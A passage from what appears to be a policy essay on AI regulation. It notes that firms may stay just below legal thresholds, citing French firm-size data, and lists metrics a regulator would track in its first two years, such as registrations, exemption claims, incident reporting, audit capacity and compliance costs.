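Firms may also stay small to avoid obligations. French law adds many duties when a company reaches 50 employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found unusually many French firms just below that size. A cluster of AI firms just under a revenue or compute threshold would suggest the same behaviour.

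### What to measure in the first two years

The authority should take its first count before the duties begin, so that it has something to compare later figures with. It should then collect:

- the number of registered firms, against an independent list that it updates every six months
- the number of firms claiming exemption, and the share of a random sample whose claims turn out to be wrong
- how it first learned of each unregistered firm, which shows which of its sources are worth the money
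- the share of known incidents that victims or journalists reported before the firm did
- the number of active auditors, the wait for an audit, and how often a second auditor rechecking the work finds something the first one missed
- the share of firms building on models without published safety tests, among covered firms and similar uncovered ones
- the hours and money that firms of each size spend on compliance, and how many stop selling the product, against similar firms outside the law
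- its own vacancies, and the number of days it takes to act on an incident report
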